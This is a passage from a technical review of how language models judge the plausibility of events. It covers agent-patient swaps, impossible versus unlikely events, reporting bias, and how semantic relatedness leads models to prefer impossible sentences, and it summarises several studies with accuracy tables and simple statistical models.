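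Lee and colleagues also tested no model larger than 774 million parameters, and they suggest repeating the experiment with larger ones such as Llama. GPT-2 small responded weakly to swapped nouns, but the larger models they tried responded more strongly, so their results are a poor guide to how current models would handle the waitress and customer example.

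## Impossible events and merely unlikely ones

Swapping the agent and the patient can make an event impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", or only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". Kauf and colleagues found that language models almost always score the plausible version higher than an impossible one, but are much less reliable when the other version is only unlikely. The table gives pairwise accuracy on the active sentences of EventsAdapt.

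| | A person and a thing (128 pairs) | Two living participants (129 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| MPT | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| GPT-J | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.77 |

All five models beat chance on both groups. On pairs with a person and a thing, MPT and RoBERTa did not differ significantly from people. On pairs with two living participants, all five models did significantly worse than people. Accuracy dropped from the first group to the second by an average of 0.18 for the models and 0.05 for people.

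Some of the correct answers may be due to chance. If the models picked at random whenever they couldn't distinguish the two options, GPT-2 distinguished them in 48 percent of the pairs with two living participants and MPT in 68 percent. For pairs with a person and a thing, the estimates range from 86 to 96 percent.

The human figures are a high standard because they come from averaging about 23 ratings per sentence, which mostly cancels out individual mistakes. The perfect score also partly reflects how the researchers screened their raters.

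### How far co-occurrence can go

Kauf and colleagues ran four older or simpler models on the same sentences to see whether simple word statistics could produce these results. One of these, TinyLSTM, is a small recurrent neural network, which processes a sentence one word at a time. It learned next-word prediction from only a million words of text.

The thematic-fit model builds a prototype of the expected patient. It lists the 200 nouns most strongly associated with the verb and the 200 most strongly associated with the agent, then keeps the nouns on both lists. It averages the vectors of the 20 best and measures how similar the actual patient is to that average. SDM, the event-graph model from the collocation tests, here scores both the agent and the patient.

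PPMI-syntax is the closest of the four to a plain record of collocations. It uses positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which is PMI with negative values set to zero, and counts a noun separately as subject and as object:

$$\text{score} = \text{PPMI}(\text{verb}, \text{subject}) + \text{PPMI}(\text{verb}, \text{object})$$

The accuracies in the last column follow from the differences between the two groups that the researchers report.

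| Model | A person and a thing | Two living participants |
|---|---|---|
| SDM | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| TinyLSTM | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thematic fit | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| PPMI-syntax | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Only the thematic-fit model was significantly better than chance on pairs with two living participants.

PPMI-syntax scores low, so the transformers are unlikely to succeed just by recording which nouns occur with which verbs. But SDM's 0.90 shows that co-occurrence data can produce high accuracy on impossible events if a model also generalizes to similar words. For example, SDM may have no record of a milliner adorning anything, but it can use its data on similar nouns. High accuracy on impossible events is therefore weak evidence for detailed event knowledge.

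The pairs with two living participants are better evidence that transformers learn something the simpler models don't. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model type, because the transformers also learned from far more text. MPT was trained on about a terabyte of data. A co-occurrence model built from that much text would have fewer gaps and might do better than chance.

### A rule about living things

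Selectional restrictions are the requirements that a verb places on its participants. For example, "buy" requires an agent that is alive or is an organization. A model that had learned only such restrictions would be right on nearly all the pairs with a person and a thing, but would do no better than chance when both participants are alive.

A model could do almost as well with an even cruder rule that requires no knowledge of buying. In English sentences with one living and one inanimate participant, the living one is usually the agent, whatever the verb.

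The models' scores on pairs with two living participants show that they have learned more than the animacy rule, but not how they solve the pairs where the rule works. Kauf and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on selectional restrictions for impossible events.

Researchers disagree about whether a selectional restriction counts as event knowledge, and *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reviews evidence on both sides. One view is that these restrictions are part of a verb's meaning, separate from knowledge of the world. Paczynski and Kuperberg found support for this view in brain responses. The N400 grew when people read that a bass "was strummed by the drummer". When they read that the bass "was strummed by the drum", there was also a P600, the later response that often follows a role swap.

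The opposing view is that there is no principled way to limit the restrictions that verbs impose. "Mail" accepts only things that people can mail, and "inflate" only things that they can inflate, so there could be about as many restrictions as verbs. It would then be hard to separate what a verb requires from what people know about mailing or inflating.

An event can also be impossible without breaking any broad restriction. A hamster can't lift a refrigerator, even though hamsters are alive and refrigerators are physical objects. Kauf and colleagues propose testing models on cases such as "She gave birth to her mother" and "The man was killed twice". In both, the participants are the right type for the verb, but the event as a whole is impossible.

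### Is the gap due to animacy or frequency?

In EventsAdapt, the sentences with two living participants differ from the other group in more than possibility. They contain slightly rarer words, and people find them harder. Kauf and colleagues therefore tested the models on 395 DTFit pairs in which the patient changes, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle." They also used 38 swapped pairs from a brain-imaging study, such as "The cop is arresting the criminal" and its reverse.

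The table compares the four groups. The average difference between people's ratings of the two versions is again at most 1, and word frequency is the logarithm of the word's count in Google Books.

| Pairs | Rating difference | Word frequency | People's accuracy | Models' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventsAdapt, a person and a thing | 0.78 | 11.1 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| DTFit, patient changed | 0.55 | 11.5 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
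| Brain-imaging study, two people | 0.76 | 11.9 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| EventsAdapt, two living participants | 0.38 | 10.8 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Word frequency does not explain the ranking. The models did best on the EventsAdapt pairs with a person and a thing, although both additional sets have more common words. The size of the plausibility difference is not enough to explain it either. People saw about as large a difference between the two versions in the imaging study as in those EventsAdapt pairs, but the models were 11 points less accurate on the imaging study's pairs.

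The imaging set is small, however, with only 38 pairs. MPT and BERT each got 34 right, or 89 percent (95 percent interval, 76 to 96 percent), and neither did significantly worse than people.

Kauf and colleagues conclude that animacy contributes to the gap but doesn't fully explain it. Their main argument is that DTFit sentences also combine a living agent with an inanimate patient, yet the models did worse on them than on the matching EventsAdapt sentences, so an inanimate patient doesn't by itself make a sentence easy.

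This comparison doesn't rule out the animacy shortcut, though. The rule about living things doesn't distinguish an award from a battle, or a cop from a criminal. It gives the answer for every pair with an impossible event and for no others. A fair test of whether models recognize impossibility needs events that are impossible for some other reason.

### Larger models and the remaining errors

Kauf and colleagues also compared seven autoregressive models, from DistilGPT-2 with 82 million parameters to MPT with 30 billion. Even the smallest did well on pairs with a person and a thing, which suggests that whatever these pairs require is easy to learn. Accuracy on pairs with two living participants rose with size, but unevenly among the largest models. GPT-J has about four times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 but was only one point more accurate, while MPT was nine points more accurate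 than GPT-J. The larger models also had more training text, so parameter count alone may not explain the improvement.

Some of the remaining errors are hardly errors, because people's average ratings contradicted the intended answer on seven of the 129 pairs with two living participants. For example, people rated "The dentist assisted the orderly" slightly more plausible than "The orderly assisted the dentist", although the dataset labels the second as the plausible version. More models also tended to fail on pairs whose two sentences people rated closer together in plausibility.

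Ambiguous labels can explain only part of the gap. If MPT and GPT-2 each got all seven of these pairs wrong, removing the pairs would raise MPT's accuracy from 84 to about 89 percent and GPT-2's from 74 to about 78 or 79 percent.

People clearly preferred the intended version in several of the 19 EventsAdapt pairs that at most two of the five models got right. Only two models scored "The principal scolded the child" above its reverse, and only one did so for "The craftsman taught the trainee", even though a trainee is almost by definition the one being taught. Only one model got "The lion chased the tour-guide" right, though the unusual hyphen may partly explain the other models' errors.

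Six of the 19 pairs describe three events, each in two wordings. For example, most models failed on both the pair about a genius who shocked a cousin and the pair about a prodigy who surprised a relative. A single rare word is unlikely to explain both failures. But people's preferences were weak for most of these six pairs, so the events may be ambiguous.

The DTFit errors look different. All five models scored "The child drank the beer" above "The child drank the coke", and "The policeman hit the ball" above "The policeman hit the demonstrator". They also favored a magician reading a newspaper over one reading a hand, although people saw little difference. In each case, the wrong answer is a common object of the verb, as in the collocation tests. All five models failed on the same nine of the 395 pairs, so this is a weakness on particular items.

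The models may also sometimes confuse who is doing what. People occasionally reinterpret an odd sentence as its more sensible reverse, and Kauf and colleagues note that ChatGPT-3.5 showed a similar bias. If a model treated "The boy tutored the nanny" as a garbled version of "The nanny tutored the boy", the two sentences would get similar scores even if the model had learned which event is more likely.

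### Events that are physically impossible

Wang, Durrett and Erk (2018), in *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge*, give an example in which animacy doesn't help. A man can swallow a candy or a paintball, but not a desk. Swallowing a paintball is possible even though people rarely do it or write about it. To tell this apart from swallowing a desk, a reader needs to know roughly how big paintballs and desks are.

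Wang and colleagues built a dataset of such events from 150 concrete verbs and 450 concrete nouns. Online workers suggested subjects and objects for the verbs, including unusual ones. The researchers combined these at random into triples of subject, verb and object, and five workers judged whether each event was physically plausible. The final dataset has 3,062 triples, balanced between plausible and implausible. All five agreed on 90 percent of them.

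A neural network that used only word vectors classified 68 percent of the triples correctly. The researchers then added human judgments of six properties: sentience, size, weight, rigidity, whether something is solid, liquid or gas, and whether it is countable. Workers placed each noun on a scale of familiar examples, which for size ran from a watch to a stadium. Adding these judgments raised accuracy to 76 percent. Of the frequent errors that the extra information corrected, 60 percent involved size or weight, as in judging whether a man can hug an ant.

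Six properties were still too few. The network had no information about edibility, for instance, so it had trouble accepting "fry an egg" while rejecting "fry a cup".

Pedinotti and colleagues turned these triples into pairs to test transformers. The two events in a pair differ in either the agent or the patient, as in "The student climbed the ship" and "The student climbed the water". Both events are unusual, so having seen one of them often in its training text helps a model less.

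| Model | Agent differs (222 pairs) | Patient differs (394 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| SDM | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| BERT-base | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| BERT-large | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 medium | – | 0.64 |

The transformers' accuracies range from 0.63 to 0.77, compared with 0.77 to 0.91 for the same models on DTFit. All are above chance, but Pedinotti and colleagues point out that some pairs may be easier than intended. In "The chair absorbed the water", for example, "water" is strongly associated with "absorb". Some of the pairs in which the agent differs may also contrast a living thing with an object, which would bring back the animacy cue.

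They summarize the result by saying that transformers "know more about what is typical than what is possible". This seems to contradict the near-perfect scores on impossible events in EventsAdapt, but the tests differ in two ways. In EventsAdapt, a possible event such as a teacher buying a laptop is also typical, and an impossible one such as a laptop buying something breaks a rule about living things. In the other test, a student climbing a ship is possible but not typical, and "The student climbed the water" is impossible without breaking any such rule. The models seem good at telling ordinary events from violations of animacy, and much worse at telling what is physically possible.

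The low scores may partly reflect the method. Each pair substitutes one word for another, so word frequency can favor either answer. One pair contrasts a cloth erasing cream with a cloth erasing a house, and "house" is the more common noun. The researchers also scored a single hidden word, which is less reliable than scoring the whole sentence. The tested models date from 2018 and 2019, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models handle physical limits.

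### Four grades of event

Hu, Sosa and Ullman tested newer models and divided events into finer categories. They wrote 70 openings, such as "chilling a drink using", each with a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. An impossible event breaks the laws of nature but can still happen in a story. An inconceivable one makes no literal sense, because the ending is the wrong type of thing.

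One group of 149 people sorted the phrases into the four grades, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable events. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100.

| Grade | Ending for "chilling a drink using" | Answers that matched the intended grade | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
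| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

When people misclassified an event, they usually put it in a neighboring category. They called 36 percent of the improbable events probable and 24 percent of the impossible ones nonsense. They could usually tell impossible events from inconceivable ones when sorting them, but rated both equally unlikely.

The researchers then measured the surprisal of each ending, averaged over its tokens, in three sizes of GPT-2 and in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They added ungrammatical endings, such as "chilling a drink using onto", for comparison. In every model, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable, impossible, inconceivable and finally ungrammatical endings. Each increase remained significant after they adjusted for how often the ending occurs in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. The inconceivable endings were more common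 in the corpus than the possible ones, so frequency could not explain their high surprisal.

A model based on counts from the same corpus failed to separate the four grades. This is good evidence that the transformers did not simply look up familiar phrases. But the count-based model uses the longest run of preceding words it can find in the corpus, even if that run occurs only once, so it can't rank endings that never followed those exact words. Its failure doesn't rule out that the transformers relied on looser associations, such as "shampoo" being more closely related to washing hair than "rainbow" is.

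Hu, Sosa and Ullman contrast their results with those of Kauf and colleagues, who found that likely and unlikely events were hard for language models to separate. They suggest that social events depend more on context than physical ones. For example, an actor might win a battle against rivals at an audition, but few situations call for chilling a drink with snow.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different measures. An average difference in surprisal can be significant even when many individual pairs come out in the wrong order. Judged by average difference, all five models in the earlier work also distinguished likely from unlikely events, since the regression on EventsAdapt found an effect of plausibility in each. The pairwise accuracies of 0.74 to 0.84 mean that 16% to 26% of pairs still came out in the wrong order.

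The models' surprisal also differs between impossible and inconceivable events, even though people rate them as equally unlikely, so it must reflect something besides likelihood. It may reflect whether the ending is the right type of thing for the phrase, which is close to a selectional restriction.

Tests of OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, at ten points between 2 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training are consistent with this. Ungrammatical endings became distinguishable from the others first. The distinction between impossible and inconceivable events also appeared earlier than the one between improbable and impossible events. Learning what could happen seems to take more text than learning which types of words go together.

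### What people leave unsaid

Because of reporting bias, even a model that learned the frequencies in its training text perfectly could misjudge unlikely events. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) examined the problem this bias creates for extracting knowledge from text. A person dies once and takes hundreds of millions of breaths, yet "a person dying" is more likely to appear in a text than "a person breathing", as Porada (2025) notes in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*.

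For two events $A$ and $B$, the effect of reporting bias is

$$\frac{P_{\text{text}}(A)}{P_{\text{text}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{world}}(A)}{P_{\text{world}}(B)} \times \frac{R(A)}{R(B)}$$

where $R$ is the average number of times people write about an event when it happens. Suppose nannies tutor boys 100 times as often as boys tutor nannies, but people write about each case of a boy tutoring a nanny 200 times as often. The unlikely event would then appear in text twice as often as the likely one. A perfect text predictor would prefer it, and would get the pair wrong.

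Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one reason why models handle impossible events better than unlikely ones. People over-report unlikely events, but impossible events never happen, so they can enter the training text only through fiction, metaphor, jokes or mistakes. Kauf and colleagues did not test this by counting how often the two versions of each event occur in the training text. If a count showed that the trainee is usually the one being taught, reporting bias could not explain why most models got that pair wrong.

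The bias does not reverse every preference. The models in *Shades of Zero* assigned lower surprisal to probable endings than to improbable ones. Recipes and instructions sometimes state the obvious, such as when they mention ovens and ice. Text also contains indirect evidence, since someone who writes about walking into a house implies that houses are bigger than people.

People face a similar problem when they can learn only from language. Kauf and colleagues cite research on blind people, whose beliefs about animal colors are consistent with the poor information about color in sighted people's speech and writing.

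Event knowledge should help fill such gaps, because someone who knows that people breathe can infer that dentists do. Porada tested whether RoBERTa makes inferences like this. *Can a Gorilla Ride a Camel?* (2019) had introduced the general approach of training a model on events found in text and testing it on the physical plausibility dataset from Wang and colleagues. Porada extracted about 3.3 million subject-verb-object triples from Wikipedia and trained RoBERTa to distinguish them from copies in which random nouns replaced the subject, the object or both.

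The test measured how often a randomly chosen plausible event scored above a randomly chosen implausible one, so guessing would give 0.5. On half of the triples from Wang and colleagues, a model based on word counts reached 0.51, RoBERTa without the extra training 0.56, and RoBERTa with it 0.64. These comparisons are harder than those in the paired test because the two events may have nothing in common. Even with the extra training, RoBERTa misjudged some events that depend on relative size, such as a dog throwing a whale.

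The model's judgments were also inconsistent. It could rate a person breathing as plausible but a dentist breathing as implausible. To measure this, Porada replaced each noun with increasingly general terms from WordNet. Plausibility should usually only rise or only fall as the terms become more general. For example, it falls from a bird flying to an animal flying to an organism flying. But about half of the model's scores were either higher than both neighboring scores or lower than both.

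A simple correction was to score every more general version of an event and keep the highest score. "The dentist breathes the helium" could then receive the high score the model gives to people breathing gases. This raised the result from 0.64 to 0.67 on the physical plausibility triples, and from 0.67 to 0.74 on events taken from games of Twenty Questions. So generalizing over types of things can recover some of what text leaves out, but it can also go too far. The correction would give "a man gives birth" the high score of "a person gives birth".

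## Words from the same scene: relatedness mistaken for plausibility

"The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" describes an impossible event, because a brake can't write tickets, while "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" is merely odd. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that language models usually give the impossible sentence in such pairs the higher probability. This is surprising given their near-perfect scores on sentence pairs like the one about the teacher and the laptop, since the rule that living things perform actions identifies the right sentence in both cases.

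Collocation is an unlikely explanation, because "brake" hardly ever follows "given a parking ticket by the". But brakes are parts of cars, and the word often appears in the same texts as "car" and "parking". A word is semantically related to its context when its meaning or topic is close to that context, whether or not the word suits its role. A model could take a shortcut by preferring words from the same scene, without working out what each thing in the scene does. This would work well on ordinary text, where the participants in an event are nearly always related to it.

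### Related words that make no sense

People respond to relatedness too. Metusalem and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they read 72 short scenarios about everyday events. In one scenario, someone visits a special exhibit at an art museum and gets in "after waiting in a long...". The next word was "line", "painting" or "toothbrush". "Painting" and "toothbrush" make equally little sense there, and nobody suggested either when asked to complete the sentence. The N400, a brain response that is larger for more surprising words, was smallest for expected words such as "line", larger for related words such as "painting", and largest for unrelated words such as "toothbrush".

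The design excludes some simpler explanations. To find the related words, the researchers asked 45 other people who or what was likely to be present at each event. They reused these words as the unrelated words in other scenarios, so the two groups had the same frequency and length. They also checked a large survey of word associations, where people almost never named the related word in response to the expected one. The expected word therefore probably did not bring the related one to mind directly.

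Metusalem and colleagues concluded that reading about an event activates knowledge of the whole event, including parts that don't fit the sentence. They also measured how related the words were to their contexts using latent semantic analysis, which estimates relatedness from how words are distributed across a large collection of texts. The related words scored 0.268 on average and the unrelated ones 0.220. The researchers considered this difference compatible with their conclusion, because texts about museums mention paintings for the same reason that people expect to see them there. It is therefore hard to classify relatedness as either event knowledge or surface statistics. Knowing that museums contain paintings is part of event knowledge, but it doesn't include knowing who does what.

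Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, ran the same scenarios through four masked and four autoregressive transformers. All eight gave the related words lower surprisal than the unrelated ones. They also tested two sets of sentences in which the related word is linked to the expected word. In one set, "The commuter drove to work in her" continues with the expected "car", the related "brakes" or the unrelated "poetry". The related words again had lower surprisal than the unrelated ones, except that BERT showed no difference on that set.

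People process a word more easily after a related word, an effect psychologists call semantic priming. Misra and colleagues found a similar effect in BERT, which was more likely to complete "I want to become a" with "pilot" when the word "airplane" came first than when "table" did.

Michaelov and Bergen were mainly interested in people. Their models only predict words, so the results show that prediction alone can produce effects of relatedness, without a separate mechanism for association. The results are less informative about whether the models have event knowledge, because neither "painting" nor "toothbrush" made sense in the sentence. A model could give "painting" a higher probability than "toothbrush" and still give both a lower probability than any word that makes sense.

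### Tests where the typical word was also the right one

Most earlier tests couldn't show whether relatedness would lead a model to a wrong answer. Researchers usually start from a typical event and alter it, so the right answer is the typical one. Typical participants also tend to be related to the rest of the sentence. In "The actor won the award", for instance, "award" is both more typical than "battle" and more closely related to actors.

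HellaSwag, a widely used benchmark, has the same limitation. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the model has to choose what happens next. The right answer comes from a description of a real video. The wrong answers are unlikely but possible.

The right answer in swapped pairs is also the typical event. Both versions contain the same words, so the words in one cannot be more closely related than the words in the other.

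Michaelov and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Jones and colleagues that came closer. It used a story about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Leaves are unusual but would work, and water would not. BERT and RoBERTa did not consistently give the unusual but possible option a higher probability than the impossible one, while GPT-3 did on average. But the story came from earlier work that had balanced the relatedness of these two options, so relatedness could neither help nor mislead the models.

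### Relatedness against possibility

To make relatedness favor the wrong answer, Michaelov and colleagues used sentences from *Concurrent use of animacy and event-knowledge during comprehension* (Vega-Mendoza, Pickering and Nieuwland, 2021), a study of human readers. Each sentence has five versions that differ only in the last noun.

| "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …" | Possible | Typical | Related to the context |
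|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

The researchers compared these versions two at a time, with 154 English pairs in each comparison. They tested only base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The paper gives the number of models as 35, but its appendix lists scores for 40 models, which have between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. The averages and ranges below use all 40. A model was right if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability.

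| Possible word | Impossible word | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 0.99 | 0.95–1.00 |
| doctor | medication | 0.93 | 0.86–0.98 |
| patient | stamp | 0.95 | 0.87–0.99 |
| guest | stamp | 0.78 | 0.68–0.85 |
| patient | medication | 0.75 | 0.69–0.79 |
| guest | medication | 0.32 | 0.17–0.43 |

In the last row, the possible word is unrelated to the context and the impossible word is related. No model reached 0.5. The best score was 0.43, from a version of BLOOM with 1.7 billion parameters, and guessing could produce a score that close to 0.5. But 36 of the 40 models scored 0.40 or less, which is clearly below chance. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters did worst and chose the impossible sentence in about five pairs out of six. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.31.

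A model that relied only on relatedness would get nearly all of these pairs wrong, so even 0.32 suggests that something else affects the scores. The two rows above it show this more directly, because the models chose the possible event about three-quarters of the time when both words were related or both were unrelated. This is still well below the near-perfect scores of earlier models on the teacher and the laptop, so those scores probably depended in part on the plausible sentence being typical.

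A simple model can estimate how much each influence counts. Suppose that the difference between the scores of the two sentences is the sum of an advantage $P$ for the possible word, an advantage $R$ for a related word, and random variation from pair to pair. If the variation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \begin{cases} \Phi(P + R) & \text{if only the possible word is related} \\ \Phi(P) & \text{if both or neither are related} \\ \Phi(P - R) & \text{if only the impossible word is related} \end{cases}$$

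where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The average accuracies of 0.95 for "patient" and "stamp" and 0.32 for "guest" and "medication" give a $P$ of about 0.6 and an $R$ of about 1.1. With these values, accuracy should be 0.73 when relatedness is equal, which is close to the observed 0.75 and 0.78. By this estimate, the models do take possibility into account, but relatedness counts for about 1.7 times as much.

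The Mandarin results are less clear. These 57 pairs, from a study by Chow and Phillips, vary the verb instead of the noun. In the main comparison, a student either "hung" a math problem, which Michaelov and colleagues classify as possible but unrelated, or "baffled" it, which is impossible but related. The 25 models trained on Mandarin averaged 0.34 accuracy, ranging from 0.22 to 0.50, much like the English result.

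But when the impossible verb was unrelated too, as in a student who "restrained" a math problem, accuracy averaged only 0.55. The models could hardly tell possible events from impossible ones even when relatedness gave no misleading cue. The materials may be partly responsible, since it isn't obvious that hanging a math problem is much more plausible than restraining one, and Chow and Phillips did not report human plausibility ratings. The impossible verb "baffled" also fits well with the roles reversed, since math problems often baffle students, so the models' errors on such items could come from ignoring roles, as with the waitress and the customer.

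### Separating relatedness from frequency

The words in the English sentences differ in other ways besides relatedness. Michaelov and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that predicts whether a given model is right about a given pair. In simplified form:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{right})}{1 - P(\text{right})} = b_0 + b_1 r_p + b_2 r_i + b_3 t_p + b_4 t_i + b_5 f_p + b_6 f_i + \ldots$$

Here $r$ is a word's relatedness to the context according to latent semantic analysis, $t$ is how plausible people rated the sentence, and $f$ is the word's frequency. The subscripts $p$ and $i$ stand for the possible and the impossible word. The remaining terms allow for differences between models and between sentence contexts.

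To test each predictor, the researchers measured how much worse the regression fitted the data without it. The table gives the resulting chi-squared statistics, where a larger value means stronger evidence that the predictor matters.

| Predictor | For the possible word | For the impossible word |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 176 | 198 |
| Typicality | 129 | 127 |
| Frequency | 394 | 303 |

As expected, models were right more often when the possible word was more related, typical or frequent, and less often when the impossible word was. Relatedness still had an effect when frequency and typicality were held constant, so its effect is not just a by-product of either.

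The evidence for an effect of word frequency is even stronger, however, and Michaelov and colleagues call frequency a possible confound for future work to study. The statistics don't measure effect size, so they can't show how much of the drop to 0.32 relatedness caused. If the possible but unrelated words were rarer on average than the impossible but related ones, frequency would account for part of the drop.

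### More parameters and more training

Larger models usually make better predictions. Michaelov and colleagues tested whether they also stop making this error, using Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. They used ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points each. The final copies had trained for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each.

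On the other English comparisons, accuracy generally rose during training, and the larger models finished with the highest scores. With "guest" against "medication", no model ever did better than chance. The model with 31 million parameters had the highest score, 0.503, before training and again within its first eight steps. That is 78 right answers out of 155 (the published scores imply one more pair than the paper reports). The fully trained models scored between 0.25 and 0.38.

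| Pythia model | patient / stamp | patient / medication | guest / stamp | guest / medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, untrained | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 14 million, fully trained | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 410 million, fully trained | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| 12 billion, fully trained | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

The smallest and largest trained models are almost equal in the last column but far apart in the others. This may be because, in the formula with $P$ and $R$, accuracy in the last column depends on the difference between the two, which hardly changes. From the smallest model to the largest, the estimate of $P$ rises from 0.06 to 0.54, and that of $R$ from 0.59 to 1.09. Larger models appear to be more sensitive to what is possible, but their sensitivity to relatedness grows by about as much.

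Michaelov and colleagues warn that the problem may get worse as models train on more data. The results only partly support this. The largest Pythia model's accuracy fell from 0.46 before training to 0.25 after 8,000 steps, but then stayed between 0.25 and 0.29 until the end of training.

In other families too, larger or newer models did not always do better. Gemma 2 did much worse than the first Gemma, and the smallest XGLM did better than the larger ones. But OLMo 2 improved from 0.35 with 7 billion parameters to 0.39 with 13 billion, and the larger Llama 3 models did slightly better than the smaller ones. All the tested models date from 2024 or earlier. None has more than 14 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether the error persists in much larger models.

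### How much simple statistics explain

These experiments use sentences designed to make relatedness misleading. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) instead measured how closely model predictions follow simple statistics in ordinary text. It tested 1,418 saved copies of models on more than 110,000 words from natural sentences that do not occur in the models' training data. The models included Pythia, versions of GPT-2, and two kinds of network that are not transformers.

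The researchers predicted the model's log probability for each word from three quantities. The first was the word's frequency. The second was its 5-gram probability, which is how often the word follows the four words before it in a large body of text, with shorter sequences used when the full one is missing. The third was the similarity between the word's vector and the average vector of the preceding words, a measure of relatedness.

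Models of different designs went through the same phases. Their predictions first came to follow word frequency. Then the influence of frequency fell while that of 5-grams rose, and finally both leveled off. Similarity affected predictions from early in training onward, even with frequency and 5-grams held constant. At the point of closest fit, the three quantities together explained 86 to 98 percent of the variance in log probabilities, depending on the model. After the earliest steps, they never explained less than half.

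The 98 percent figure applies to an early stage, when predictions depend mostly on word frequency, so it is not strong evidence that models learn only surface statistics. The fit then declined, most of all in the largest Pythia models, which were starting to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. In those models, up to half of the variance remained unexplained.

Even a close fit between similarity and a model's predictions would not rule out event knowledge. A model with knowledge of what happens in museums would give high probabilities to words related to museums, so its predictions would correlate with similarity whether or not it used similarity as a shortcut. Like the correlated scores of swapped sentences, a good fit over all words is also weak evidence of which of two words in the same sentence a model gives the higher probability.

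### Readers are influenced but still judge correctly

The original study by Vega-Mendoza and colleagues tested people on sentences like the one about the cure. In one example, a prescription for a mental disorder is written by a psychiatrist, a schizophrenic, a guard, a pill or a fence. When participants had to judge whether each sentence was plausible, the N400 was smaller for living things than for objects, and smaller for related words than for unrelated ones. The two effects appeared to be independent, much as $P$ and $R$ are in the formula. In a second experiment without the judgment task, the N400 was still smaller for living things, but relatedness made no difference.

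An earlier experiment by Paczynski and Kuperberg found that relatedness reduced the N400 only for living things. They argued that readers first check whether a noun is the right kind of thing for the verb. If so, relatedness could not reduce the N400 to "medication" as the discoverer of a cure. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues did not find this pattern, so it is uncertain whether readers make this check first.

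Relatedness can affect people's first response without changing their judgment. In *Situational expectancy or association?*, Rabs, Delogu and colleagues (2022) had German speakers read about a woman called Kathy who plays Monopoly, counts her money and buys either Boardwalk or cotton candy. Some versions say she is playing "instead of going to the annual fair". The fair makes cotton candy a related word, but no more plausible as a purchase in the game. Mentioning the fair reduced the N400 for "cotton candy", but it was still larger than for "Boardwalk". Plausibility ratings did not improve. On a scale from 1 to 7, stories with the unexpected purchase averaged 2.3 when they mentioned the fair and 2.6 when they didn't, while stories with the expected purchase averaged at least 5.5.

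Rabs and colleagues suggest that association could also explain Metusalem's results, since the expected words have more associates in their contexts than the other words. As with role swaps, people's first response can differ from their considered judgment, whereas a model's probability is a single number that combines relatedness with everything else that makes a word likely. When a model gives "brake" a higher probability than "explorer", it may lack the information that brakes can't write tickets, or it may have that information but give more weight to relatedness.

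The English sentences also test only one kind of impossibility, an object doing something that requires a living agent. The low scores are unlikely to be explained by sensible readings that researchers overlooked, such as taking "by the medication" as the start of "by the medication company". Michaelov and colleagues added a full stop to every sentence, so a model's score includes the probability that the sentence ends there. People also rated the impossible English sentences as less plausible than the possible ones.

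A further experiment could keep relatedness constant and change only the role. A model could score "medication" and "guest" after "The scientist discovered the" and again after "The scientist was discovered by the". Both openings are about the same topic, so the frequency of the two nouns and their relatedness to the scene would largely cancel out in the quantity

$$\left[\log \frac{P(\text{medication})}{P(\text{guest})}\right]_{\text{discovered the}} - \left[\log \frac{P(\text{medication})}{P(\text{guest})}\right]_{\text{was discovered by the}}$$

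A clearly positive value would mean that the model treats medications as things scientists discover rather than as discoverers, even if "medication" were still the more probable word in both sentences. Researchers could add verbs such as "cured", for which a medication is a good agent, to check that the result was more than a general preference for living things after "by the".

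## What can be read from a model's internal states

When a model assigns "brake" a higher probability than "explorer" as the writer of a parking ticket, the probabilities can't show whether it lacks the relevant knowledge or gives that knowledge too little weight. But the model computes these probabilities from thousands of internal numbers, called activations, which researchers can search for information the probabilities don't reveal.

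### How a probe works

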